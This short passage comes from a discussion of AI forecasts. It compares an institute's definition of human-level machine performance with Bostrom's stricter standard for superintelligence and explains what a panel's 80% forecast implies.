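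The institute's definition requires a machine to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Bostrom's standard is higher, and a machine could meet the institute's by thinking exactly as people do. The panel's 80% forecast is therefore for a machine that need not be superintelligent or non-human, and it still leaves a one-in-five chance that most of the panel won't have seen such a machine by the end of the century.
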